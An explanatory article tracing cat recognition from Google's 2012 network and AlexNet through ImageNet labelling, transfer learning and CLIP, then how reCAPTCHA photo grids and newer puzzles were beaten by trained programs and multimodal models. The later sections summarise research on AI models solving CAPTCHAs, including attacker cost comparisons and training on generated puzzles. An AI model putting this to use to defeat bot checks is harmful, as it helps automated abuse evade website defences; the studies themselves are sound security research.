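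The other argument was about computing power. *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post that a Google employee wrote in the week of the conference, called computation "the key limiting factor for machine learning". The employee thought faster computers had made little difference over the previous twenty years because the leading methods, such as support-vector machines, could not make good use of them. Google had now built a network about 100 times larger and got better results, though the employee conceded that it "still fails 85% of the time".

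X, the Google laboratory where the project began, says the team played a central part in bringing deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) from universities into commercial products. This is the company's opinion of its own work, but other researchers also valued the paper, which received an honourable mention in ICML's *Test of Time Award* in 2022, ten years after the team presented it at that conference.

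Ng was less sure that computing power was enough. He told Markoff it would be "fantastic" if researchers only had to run existing methods on a larger scale, but his gut feeling was that they did not yet have the right one.

### The 2013 repetition on three machines

A year later, Ng and colleagues at Stanford and the chip maker Nvidia repeated the experiment with much less equipment. They trained a network with 1.8 billion weights on three machines in a couple of days (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). Each machine had four graphics processors, chips that can do many calculations at once.

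The main difficulty was moving data between the processors. A graphics processor could calculate the corrections from one picture in milliseconds, but sending 250 million weights to another machine over an ordinary network took at least eight seconds. The researchers therefore assigned each processor one area of the picture, so that it kept its own weights and exchanged only the values its neighbours needed. They also connected the machines with much faster links.

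They collected ten million new pictures from YouTube and searched for the best units as Google's team had done. The table compares the results.

| Network | Faces | Upper or whole bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 1 billion weights, 1,000 machines | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Stanford, 1.8 billion weights, 3 machines | 88.2% | 80.2% | 73.0% |
| Stanford, 11.2 billion weights, 16 machines | 86.5% | 74.5% | 69.4% |

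Always answering "no" would have scored about 65 per cent in every case. The two teams' test pictures were not identical, so small differences between their results mean little. The repetition is good evidence that the original result was not an accident of one training run, though it was not fully independent, because Ng belonged to both teams and Le helped with the second experiment.

It also showed that the method did not need 1,000 machines. But the largest network did worse than the smaller one on all three kinds of object, which counted against the idea that more computing power would be enough. Coates and colleagues added non-linear functions to the largest network and adjusted its settings extensively, but the results improved only slightly.

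The researchers also trained all the layers of a network together instead of one stage at a time. This reduced the total that training was meant to minimise, but the units got no better at detecting objects. A network can therefore improve at rebuilding pictures without getting better at detecting cats.

Larger networks did help when researchers used labels. In *Project Adam* (2014), Chilimbi, Suzue and colleagues at Microsoft trained convolutional networks on the 22,000 ImageNet categories, using only labelled pictures. A network with 1.1 billion connections, about the size of Google's, got 24 per cent of pictures right, and one with over two billion got 29.8 per cent. Google's best network had reached 15.8 per cent with the help of ten million unlabelled pictures. Microsoft's larger network trained for ten days on 62 machines, while Google's training on labelled pictures had taken a week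 on 2,000 machines.

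## What it has cost to train a cat recogniser since 2012

Training a cat recogniser takes labelled pictures, computation and human design. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a network, later named AlexNet, on 1.28 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for computer games. It made far fewer mistakes than any program with hand-designed features. Today, someone who wants a program to tell cats from dogs can start with a network that somebody else has trained, and needs only a few hundred photographs, or none. The people who trained that network have already done much of the work.

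### How ImageNet got its labels

AlexNet's photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li started planning in 2006. Most researchers were then trying to improve their models, and Li and Deng (2017) recall in *Where have we been?* that she wanted to turn their attention to data. Her team took its categories from WordNet, which groups English words by meaning and has about 80,000 groups of nouns. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) write in *ImageNet* that they hoped to find 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of these groups, or about 50 million in total.

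A program collected candidate pictures from several search engines. The engines limited the number of results per search, so the program added related words, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Li (2010) reports in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* that the category "kitty" had 69,000 candidates. But only 59 per cent of the candidates for "domestic cat" showed one, and the average for mammals was 26 per cent, so people had to check every picture.

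Li estimated how long this would take for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, if three people checked every picture at a speed of two pictures per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds, or 19 years.

This assumes that somebody works day and night. At 2,000 hours a year, the job would take one person 83 years.

The team first tried using undergraduates, then considered letting a program do part of the work. But according to Li and Deng, a collection labelled by machine can only be as good as the best programs of its time. Microsoft had faced the same difficulty with Asirra. Li's team turned to Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2008. ImageNet had no pictures that July, three million by December, and 11 million by April 2010. The work involved 49,000 workers from 167 countries.

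Each worker saw a definition and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on the ones that matched. Some workers did not read the definitions, so the team added a short quiz. The number of votes a picture needed depended on the category. For each category, at least ten people first voted on a sample of pictures, and the team used the results to calculate how reliable a smaller number of votes would be.

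| Votes | Chance that the picture shows a cat | Chance that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 85% | 69% |
| Two yes | 97% | 83% |
| Three yes | 99% | 90% |
| Two yes, one no | 85% | 68% |

Two votes were enough for the team to be 95 per cent sure that a photograph showed a cat, but a Burmese cat needed more than three.

Other people checked a sample of 80 categories and found that 99.7 per cent of the pictures were correctly labelled. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the same rate for the test photographs of the contest based on ImageNet, with five wrong labels out of 1,500.

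### The 2012 contest

The annual contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. In 2012 the organisers supplied 1,281,167 photographs for training and 100,000 for testing. Each photograph had only one label but might show several objects, so a program could make five guesses. Its *top-5 error* was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

The categories included 120 breeds of dog but only five kinds of domestic cat. No category had more than 1,300 training photographs, so AlexNet learned about domestic cats from at most 6,500 pictures, about 0.5 per cent of the total.

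The table gives the results that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, along with the best entries of the two previous years.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Best entry, 2010 | 28.2% |
| Best entry, 2011 | 25.8% |
| Runner-up, 2012 | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Average of five AlexNets | 16.4% |
| Average of seven, two of them first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

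The fairest comparison of error rates in the contest is between AlexNet's 16.4 per cent and the runner-up's 26.2 per cent, because both came from averaging several classifiers. Accounts often use the winning entry's 15.3 per cent instead, but that entry had used extra training pictures. Even a single AlexNet made 31 per cent fewer errors than the runner-up.

Hand-designed features had almost stopped improving by then. The contest may have become slightly harder in 2012, when the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, but the earlier fall in the error rate, from 28.2 to 25.8 per cent, was also small.

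### How AlexNet classifies a photograph

AlexNet is a convolutional network with eight layers of weights. It classifies a photograph as follows.

1. The program shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, and cuts out the central square. It gives the network a patch of 224 by 224 pixels from this square, or 150,528 numbers.
2. The first layer applies 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The filters move four pixels at a time and produce 290,400 values.
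3. Four more convolutional layers apply 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters to the output of the layer below. Pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers.
4. Two layers of 4,096 units each combine information from the whole patch.
5. The last layer gives each of the 1,000 categories a score. The program converts the scores into probabilities.

In the last step, the program turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. If there were only three categories, with scores of 3 for "tabby", 2 for "Persian cat" and 0 for "sofa", the results would be 20.1, 7.4 and 1. Their total is 28.5, so the probabilities are about 71, 26 and 4 per cent. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label.

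The five convolutional layers contain only 2.3 million of AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights but do more than 90 per cent of the calculations, because they apply each filter at many positions. Removing any one of the middle layers, despite their few weights, raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about two percentage points.

With almost 50 weights for every training photograph, the network could easily have memorised the training set. The first of the researchers' two main methods to prevent this was to vary the photographs. The program cut a patch of 224 by 224 pixels from the larger square, starting at any of 32 × 32 places, and could also mirror it, which gives 2,048 versions of each picture. It also changed the colours slightly to imitate different lighting.

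The second method was *dropout*, which switched off a random half of the units in the two 4,096-unit layers each time the network processed a training picture. Because a unit could not depend on any particular other unit being active, it had to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

Krizhevsky trained each network on about 90 passes through the training set, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. Training one network took about 6.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, according to the textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*. At full speed, a card could do 1.6 trillion operations a second and an ordinary processor of the time about 0.2 trillion, so the processor would have needed at least 38 days.

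This speed mattered because the first attempt did not win the contest. Krizhevsky kept the computer in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent a year adjusting the settings and retraining the network (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). In that time he could fit in more than 60 full runs one after another, compared with at most nine on the processor.

### Old methods on a larger scale

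Most of AlexNet's ingredients were old. Researchers had worked out backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, and others had already replaced the traditional unit functions with max(0, *z*). A Swiss laboratory had also used graphics cards to train DanNet, a network that won four image recognition contests in 2011, though with smaller collections of pictures.

Dropout was new, and came from the same group in Toronto. Krizhevsky had also written unusually fast software for graphics cards and found a way to divide one network between two of them. This allowed a larger network, with a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a network with half as many filters on a single card. Evening out the responses of neighbouring filters lowered the error by another 1.2 points, and overlapping the pooling areas lowered it by 0.3. The function max(0, *z*) mainly saved time. In a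 small trial, a network that used it learned six times faster than one with a traditional function.

These measured gains are much smaller than the gap to the runner-up. In a later prologue to their paper, Krizhevsky and his colleagues attribute the gap to how the two approaches use data. When researchers design the features by hand, extra pictures help the classifier weigh those features but cannot supply a missing one, as with Fleuret and Geman's cat detector. A network with enough weights can use extra pictures to learn new features at every layer.

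According to the same prologue, networks with many layers disappointed researchers in the 1980s because there were too few labelled pictures and far too little computing power to train them. Many people wrongly concluded that such networks were impossible to train.

More computation was not enough without suitable training. On a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, a network like AlexNet identified 32.6 per cent of pictures correctly on its first guess. The Google network that had used 16,000 processor cores to learn from unlabelled pictures had reached 19.2 per cent on a similar version.

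Other researchers quickly switched to convolutional networks. In 2013, 24 teams entered the contest, more than in the previous three years combined, and most of them used such networks. The best top-5 error fell to 6.7 per cent in 2014, 3.57 per cent in 2015 and 2.25 per cent in 2017, when the organisers ended the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A person who had practised the task had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. Some of those errors came from confusing similar breeds or forgetting that a category existed, so the result does not mean that people had trouble recognising cats.

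### How much less computation the same accuracy needs

Better hardware soon cut the time it took to train AlexNet. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) gives a training time of 75 hours on a single newer card, less than a third of the card-hours Krizhevsky needed.

Better methods also reduced the amount of calculation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the operations needed to train well-known networks to AlexNet's accuracy, which in their version was 79.1 per cent with five guesses per image. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, needed about 11 times fewer passes through the training set than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as many operations, so the total fell only about fourfold. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass, so the total fell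 44-fold.

At that rate, Krizhevsky's two cards could have reached AlexNet's accuracy in three hours. This figure is rough, because some newer networks save operations in ways that graphics cards cannot fully exploit. AlexNet also trained for longer than it needed to. It would have been almost as accurate if it had stopped after 62 passes, and the saving would then have been 30-fold.

If computer chips followed Moore's law, the long-standing trend for the number of components on a chip to double every two years, they became about 11 times more efficient over the same seven years. Multiplied together, the two savings would have cut the cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of about 480.

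In a contest to reach a harder target, about 93 per cent accuracy with five guesses, the cost of training also fell, from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Hernandez and Brown point out that better methods explain only part of this drop, since cheaper rented computers and more efficient use of the hardware also helped.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, object that the 44-fold figure depends on the chosen target. Newer methods seem to save little computation if an old network can reach the target with a little more, and an enormous amount if the target is so hard that the old network may never reach it. They instead fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated that better methods halved the necessary computation every nine months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months.

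But the nine-month estimate has an uncertainty range of four to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every 25 months gives a tenfold reduction, while halving every four months gives a two-million-fold reduction. The newer estimate is therefore consistent with the older one, and nobody knows the rate precisely.

### Whether data, computation or algorithms mattered most

Erdil and Besiroglu also tried to divide the credit for the improvement since AlexNet. This is difficult because the effect of each change depends on the others. Suppose an old network gets 60 per cent right. A better method alone raises this to 70, more computation alone raises it to 65, and both together raise it to 85. If the method comes first, it adds 10 points and the computation adds 15. If the computation comes first, it adds 5 and the method adds 20. They averaged over all possible orders, which in this example gives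 15 points to the method and 10 to the computation.

| Improvement | Methods | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 (2015) | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e (2022) | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Methods mattered most at first, and computation and data became more important later. In the first row, data accounts for none of the improvement because both networks used the same 1.28 million photographs. The comparison starts with AlexNet, so it cannot measure how much ImageNet contributed to AlexNet's performance.

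The people involved mostly credit the data. Li and Deng argue that collecting pictures on a large scale achieved what better models had not. They had an interest in this view, but Krizhevsky and his colleagues, who could have credited their own network, also called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient".

The events of 2010 to 2012 support a slightly weaker conclusion. The contestants of 2010 and 2011 had over a million labelled pictures, but they used hand-designed features and still made at least 25 per cent errors. DanNet was a convolutional network that ran on graphics cards, but its results in smaller contests did not persuade most vision researchers. Hsu concludes that networks, data and graphics cards each depended on the others. The labelled pictures were probably the hardest of the three to obtain, because labelling them took tens of thousands of people nearly two years. Anyone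 could buy the cards in a shop and read about the networks in old papers.

Methods and computation are also hard to separate, because some better methods help only people who can afford to run them on a large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who added modern techniques to a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. Its errors fell by more than half without any extra data or computation. But when he tried a miniature vision Transformer, a newer type of network, with the same small amount of computation, it did badly.

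### Reusing a trained network

A person who wants a cat recogniser can start with a network already trained for another task, a method called *transfer learning*, instead of repeating AlexNet's training.

This works because the layers before the last one have learned features useful for recognising many objects. Krizhevsky and his colleagues compared photographs using the 4,096 values that AlexNet calculates just before its final scores. The closest matches for a photograph of a dog or an elephant showed the same kind of animal, often in a different pose, although the pixels were very different.

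A programmer can adapt AlexNet to tell cats from dogs by replacing its last layer, which gives the 1,000 scores, with a single weighted sum. Only 4,097 numbers then need training, one weight for each of the 4,096 values and a constant, so a few hundred labelled photographs can be enough.

Processing 500 photographs once takes about 10<sup>12</sup> operations, 650,000 times fewer than training AlexNet, and one of Krizhevsky's cards could do it in a couple of seconds. The program can store the results and train the new weights on them almost instantly. Labelling them takes much longer: 21 minutes at the speed assumed earlier for Golle's photographs, about two and a half seconds each.

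Programmers can also continue training all the weights, which is known as fine-tuning. This requires more computation but lets the features adapt. In 2012 the Toronto team trained a network on the whole of ImageNet and then fine-tuned it for the contest's 1,000 categories. Its top-5 error was 16.6 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent for a network trained only on the contest's photographs, although the fine-tuned network also had an additional layer, which may explain part of the difference.

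Transfer is especially easy for cats and dogs because ImageNet already contains both. A programmer could add up AlexNet's probabilities for its five kinds of cat and for its 120 breeds of dog, and choose the larger total, without labelling any new photographs. Objects unlike anything in ImageNet, such as cells under a microscope, usually need more examples.

### Recognising cats from a written description

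Some later models can sort pictures into categories that nobody chose in advance. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text.

CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers. During training, the program takes a large batch of pictures and captions and adjusts both networks so that the lists for a picture and its own caption become more similar and those for mismatched pairs less similar. A caption such as "our cat asleep on the stairs" therefore serves as a label, even though its writer didn't intend it as one.

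To tell cats from dogs with CLIP, a user writes "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the program chooses the description whose list of numbers is more similar to the picture's. No further training is necessary. CLIP's best version got 76 per cent of ImageNet's photographs right on its first guess, without training on ImageNet's labels. AlexNet, which had trained on them, got about 63 per cent right.

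Learning without any text has also improved. Meta released DINOv3 for download in August 2025. Its largest version has seven billion weights and learned its features from 1.7 billion unlabelled pictures. Like Google's 2012 network, it still needs a few labels or some text before it can call anything a cat.

Multimodal models go further than CLIP by answering questions about a picture in ordinary language. A user can send a photograph and ask whether it shows a cat, how many there are, or whether one is hiding behind the curtain.

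### Three ways to get a cat recogniser

The table compares the costs of the three approaches, assuming that labelling costs ten dollars an hour, a multimodal model costs one dollar per million tokens (the small units in which providers measure text and pictures), and a photograph with a short question uses 1,000 tokens. Actual prices vary a lot between models.

| | Training AlexNet, 2012 | Adapting a trained network today | Asking a multimodal model |
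|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures for training | 1,281,167 | 500 | None |
| Labels | 1,281,167, in 1,000 categories | 500, in two categories | None |
| Hardware | Two graphics cards for games | An ordinary PC | The provider's computers |
| Time | 5–6 days per network | About 20 minutes, mostly for labelling | Seconds per picture |
| Approximate price | $1,000 for the cards, at least $20,000 for the labels | $3.50 | 0.1 cents per picture |

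The price of AlexNet's labels is a rough minimum. If about one candidate picture in four was right, workers had to look at five million to find 1.28 million good ones. At three votes per picture and two votes a second, this takes about 2,050 hours. Electricity added about $8, for two cards drawing 250 watts each for five and a half days. The table leaves out the most skilled labour, the year Krizhevsky spent making adjustments. With AlexNet, designing a network replaced designing features, but it also took an expert's time.

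The Toronto team did not pay for the labels, because Li's team gave ImageNet away to researchers. Someone who adapts an existing network today also pays for neither ImageNet's labels nor the network's original training, which was often done by a university or a company such as Google or Meta.

The initial training cost was much higher for models that learn from captions. OpenAI used 256 graphics processors for 12 days, or about 74,000 processor-hours, to train the largest CLIP model of the best-performing type. At two dollars an hour, the run would cost about $150,000, not counting failed experiments and salaries. Most of the people who took the pictures and wrote the captions received nothing. Companies that build multimodal models fund far larger training runs with money from investors and customers, so each user covers only a tiny part of the cost.

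At these prices, asking a multimodal model is cheaper for up to about 3,500 photographs. Beyond that, it is cheaper to label 500 and adapt a network, so someone attacking a test like Asirra would choose that method. Using a multimodal model on the twelve photographs in one challenge would cost 1.2 cents, and paying a person a dollar an hour to solve it would cost about 0.8 cents. An adapted network would cost almost nothing per challenge, and the attacker could collect the 500 training photographs from 42 challenges.

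## Photo grids after 2014 and the move to checking devices

Google began using photographs as a security test in 2014, the year Microsoft closed Asirra, its test in which users picked out cats. The photographs were part of a new version of reCAPTCHA, which estimated how likely each visitor was to be a program and showed challenges mainly to suspicious visitors. Within two years, researchers had built a program that passed most of the photo challenges. By 2026 Google was trying out checks in which visitors do not have to recognise anything. One requires an approved phone, and another films the visitor's hand.

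These changes affect much of the web. *CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) reports that about 10.2 million websites use reCAPTCHA, 90 per cent of all those that use a CAPTCHA.

### The risk score

Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, in *I Am Robot*, a study from 2016, describe how the new version worked.

1. The visitor ticks a box on the web page.
2. The browser tells Google which website the visitor is on and sends the results of some checks on the browser itself. It also sends Google's cookie, a small file that lets Google recognise a browser it has seen before.
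3. Google's software uses this information to calculate how likely the visitor is to be an honest person.
4. A visitor with a high score passes without doing anything else. A visitor with a low score gets a challenge and has 55 seconds to answer it.
5. The website asks Google whether the visitor passed. The result expires after about two minutes.

A photo challenge consisted of a sample picture, a hint such as "wine", and nine more pictures. The visitor had to select the ones that showed the same thing as the sample.

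Over the first six months, these photo grids gradually replaced the easier distorted-text tests. Google kept the hardest text for visitors who had solved many challenges or whose browsers had failed certain checks. Programs could already read this text, but Sivakorn and colleagues suggest that Google meant it for people paid to solve CAPTCHAs, who found it harder than the photographs.

In 2017 Google removed even the tick box for many visitors. Google (2017) reported that millions of people a day were passing without a click. In the same announcement, Google offered reCAPTCHA to Android apps, along with a service that checked the phone itself, nine years before it introduced a phone check for websites.

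A risk score depends on information that only Google has, not on a hard AI problem, so it is not a CAPTCHA in the sense of the 2003 theory. A browser gets a high score when its history and behaviour look like an ordinary person's. Programs can learn to imitate these too, and *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which they did.

The score also works best for people whom Google can track across the web. The cookie could link visitors to their earlier activity even if they had not logged in or were using a private window. Someone who deletes cookies gives Google less evidence that they are human, and will probably see more challenges.

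Some websites cannot use this method. Pogorelec (2026), in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, describes sites whose visitors switch off JavaScript, the language of programs that run inside web pages, to avoid tracking. Without JavaScript, these sites cannot observe mouse movements or time clicks, so they must rely on the puzzle alone to keep out bots.

### Programs that passed the photo grids

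Sivakorn and colleagues' program passed 70.78 per cent of reCAPTCHA's photo challenges, taking about 19 seconds for each. If all nine photographs had to be right, the program classified about 96 per cent of individual photographs correctly. When the researchers limited it to what an ordinary computer could do offline, it passed 41.57 per cent of the challenges, or about 91 per cent per photograph on the same assumption. It passed 83.5 per cent of the challenges in a similar test on Facebook.

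The researchers also found weaknesses in the risk score. A program could pass the tick-box check more than 50,000 times a day from one internet address. They reported their results to Google, which then changed both the score and the photo challenges.

Even a good risk score cannot make up for a weak challenge. Suppose the score correctly sends nine out of ten programs to the photo grid. At the 2016 pass rate, the share of programs that get through is still

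0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7078 ≈ 74 per cent.

Later programs did better. According to Zhang and Zhou, Andreas Plesner and two colleagues solved reCAPTCHA's photo challenges with nearly 100 per cent accuracy in 2024, using a network trained to detect objects. Zhang and Zhou warn, however, that researchers test such networks under controlled conditions, so the results may not reflect how the networks would do on a live website.

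People make more mistakes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid solvers passed about 80 to 90 per cent of challenges on the first attempt, taking from a few seconds to tens of seconds. In 2023 Andrew Searles and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, used 14,000 challenges to study how long people needed for ten common types of CAPTCHA. Most of the popular websites they looked at had reCAPTCHA.

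If programs pass nearly every photo challenge, repeating the challenge keeps out more people than programs. Distorted text already kept out more people than programs by 2014. Zhang and Zhou report that people read it correctly only 33 per cent of the time, though this figure is presumably for the hardest text.

### Multimodal models on 18 types of puzzle

Researchers had built the programs of 2016 and 2024 specifically for photo challenges, but a multimodal model can attempt any puzzle that consists of a picture and written instructions. In a study published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested six such models on 378 puzzles of 18 types. They counted GPT-5.1 as two models because they ran it with two different settings, which brought their total to seven.

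The average pass rate was 42 per cent when the models got the same instructions as people, and 43 per cent when the researchers rewrote the instructions for them. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with about 61 per cent.

The type of puzzle mattered much more than the wording. On eleven types, the models passed more than 40 per cent of the time on average. These included picking out animals or other objects in a grid and choosing the path that leads to a marked place. On six types they averaged less than 20 per cent:

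- clicking icons in a given order
- placing a dot at the end of a car's route
- clicking on the largest of several regions
- adding up the numbers on dice
- finding every square of a large picture that contains part of an object
- rotating an object to match a given direction

A model that passes 40 per cent of the time is already a threat if the website allows several attempts. With a pass rate *p*, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is

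1 − (1 − *p*)³,

which is 78 per cent for a pass rate of 40 per cent and 94 per cent for a pass rate of 60 per cent.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that models solve the easier types at about the same cost as people, but their own figures are less clear. Models cost up to ten cents per pass on one of these types, while paid solvers charged between 0.5 and 2 cents. The estimates for models also left out hidden "reasoning" text, for which the researchers had no figures. At 2025 prices, hiring people was probably still cheaper in many cases.

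### Clicking on the eyes

The researchers then tried to repair one of the easiest types, in which the user selects every picture of a certain animal, such as a fox. In the new version, the user has to click within 15 pixels of each of the animal's visible eyes. Some animals face the camera and others are in profile, so the number of visible eyes varies.

| Model | Pass rate, selecting animals | Pass rate, clicking on eyes |
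|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | over 95% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | over 90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 90% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | over 80% | 20.0% |

Some models clicked on the cheek, where the animal's second eye would have been if the animal had faced the camera. Others clicked on the face but too far from the eye.

The researchers say in their paper's summary that the redesign reduced the pass rate from over 95 per cent to 0. This is true of OpenAI's models, but an attacker can choose whichever model does best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get through 55 per cent of the time with three attempts. Even with one attempt, its pass rate is far above the 1 per cent at which Bursztein and colleagues considered a text test broken.

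The scores of zero are also uncertain. Scores of 23.3 and 20 per cent would fit seven and six correct answers out of 30. If each model was given 30 puzzles, one with a true pass rate of 9 per cent would still fail all of them about one time in 17.

The researchers did not test the new version on people. They argue that people find it natural to point at eyes, which is probably true of most people. But someone with an unsteady hand, or with a large finger on a small screen, may find it hard to point within 15 pixels of an eye. The researchers acknowledge that harder puzzles can burden some users, and advise websites to measure how often people fail before adopting one.

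They also sent their findings to Google, which closed the report in January 2026 as out of scope because it did not describe a technical fault in Google's systems.

### Why programs could name objects first

One likely reason is that the labels and captions in training data usually name what is in a picture without giving its exact position. A model can learn what a cat looks like from a photo captioned "our cat asleep on the stairs", but not which pixels show its left eye.

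Image recognisers also learn to ignore position. Pooling in a convolutional network, for example, discards some of the information about where a cat is. Many newer networks work differently, but training them to name objects still does little to make them retain exact positions.

Clicking on a point also requires far more precision than choosing a picture. If a grid of nine pictures measures 600 by 600 pixels, each picture is 200 pixels wide, so a model can be off by 50 pixels and often still choose the right one. Each picture covers about 57 times the area within 15 pixels of an eye.

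Models sometimes describe the right place but cannot give its coordinates. Pogorelec reports on a study at Bern University of Applied Sciences in which models had to click on the one coloured ring with a gap in it. One model correctly described it as a cyan ring in the lower central area, but the point it gave was too far from the ring. In another puzzle, a model called Grok found the insects in a grid of nine pictures but gave the fourth picture's number as 5, and once chose number 10, which did not exist.

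Other mistakes involved more than writing down the wrong coordinates. When GPT-5 had to find the end of a car's route, it correctly explained how to follow the path but clicked more than 700 pixels from the target. Its description also placed the end of the path low in the picture, while the real end was 660 pixels higher.

In counting puzzles, a single misread die makes the total wrong. In one, GPT-5 answered 92 instead of 69. It added its numbers correctly but misread the dice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that it sometimes included the sides of dice as well as their tops, or counted the same die twice.

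### Whether locating and counting will stay hard

Several results suggest that wording is only part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave GPT-5 two solved examples of each hard type, its pass rate rose from 0 to 50 per cent for rotating objects and from 10 to 25 per cent for clicking icons in order. It passed no puzzles of the other four types. In the puzzle with squares of a large picture, the examples did harm, because GPT-5 described the example picture instead of the one it had to solve.

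In another experiment, GPT-5 could look back at its failed attempts before trying again. It passed within three attempts 24.4 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 21 per cent without this help. All the models did badly on three types of puzzle from other collections. They passed 17 of 210 puzzles that required finding an object from its relation to others, 6 of 210 that required counting symbols, and none of 140 that required counting holes in shapes.

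But nobody had trained these general-purpose models for the puzzles. In *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on eight types of puzzle, and its average pass rate was 82.9 per cent. Without such training, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 45.8 per cent on the same test and GPT-5 averaged 33.6 per cent. The small model also passed 71 per cent of puzzles from real websites. The table shows its results on three of the types that were hard in the earlier study.

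| Puzzle | GPT-5, earlier study | GPT-5, *CaptchaMind* | Gemini 3 Pro | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking icons in order | 10% | 67% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Adding up dice | 0% | 42% | 63% | 72.5% |
| Rotating an object | 0% | 3.5% | 50% | 86% |

GPT-5's results differ so much between the two studies that neither shows how good it is at these tasks in general. The earlier study had only ten icon puzzles and eleven dice puzzles, while the later one had 200 of each. In the later study, the models also received feedback after each icon click on whether the click was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's results show that a model can be fairly good at counting but fail completely at clicking in order.

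Computer-generated puzzles have a more basic weakness. If a website's computer can generate puzzles with their answers, an attacker's computer can do the same and produce unlimited training data without human labelling. Golle had to obtain thousands of labelled photographs to attack Asirra, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues had a program generate 2,000 training puzzles of each type. Fifty volunteers who tried to distinguish generated puzzles from real ones were right 51 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

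Changing its puzzles may protect a website only briefly. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) quotes research on a program that learns from each challenge and was 85.4 per cent accurate across 16 categories of picture. In a one-year simulation, the website altered its pictures every month to mislead the program, but the program's accuracy recovered each time.

General-purpose models are improving as well, though unevenly. In the Bern study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven out of ten puzzles in which a round piece of a photograph had to be turned until it fitted. Grok and the older GPT-4o each solved one, about what random guessing among the eight possible positions would achieve. Grok's results on the insect puzzle went from very poor to almost perfect when the researchers switched on its reasoning mode.

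By contrast, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) and *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, during testing, spent so long going over the pictures in an odd-one-out CAPTCHA that the challenge expired. Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a game made up of CAPTCHA-like tasks.

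The remaining gap therefore seems unlikely to last. Puzzles that involve locating and counting may work for a while against people who use an unmodified general-purpose model. They offer much less protection against someone who trains a program for a particular test, and none against someone who pays people to solve it.

### The QR-code challenge

On 22 April 2026 Google announced a challenge that does not depend on recognition. It is part of Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes as a way to check people, bots and AI agents.

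Most visitors would not notice it, because the software assesses them in the background. But if an order looks risky, for example, the website can show a QR code that the customer has to scan with a smartphone, as heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* explains.

Google no longer assumes that a website wants to keep out every program, because an AI agent may be comparing prices or buying something on a customer's behalf. The new service lets such agents prove their identity cryptographically, and websites can set rules for them. A website could, for instance, let a known shopping agent look up prices but apply stricter rules when the agent tries to pay.

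The QR code works on an Android phone only if the phone has version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play Services, Google's background software, according to Google's support page. An iPhone needs iOS 15 or later. Critics describe the check as *remote attestation*, in which a device proves to a distant computer that it is running approved software.

A successful scan is evidence that an approved phone took part. It does not show that the person with the phone is the customer, or that the phone's owner is not scanning codes for money, although Zhen says it proves "human presence". Google's other stated aim, to make automated fraud too expensive, is more plausible.

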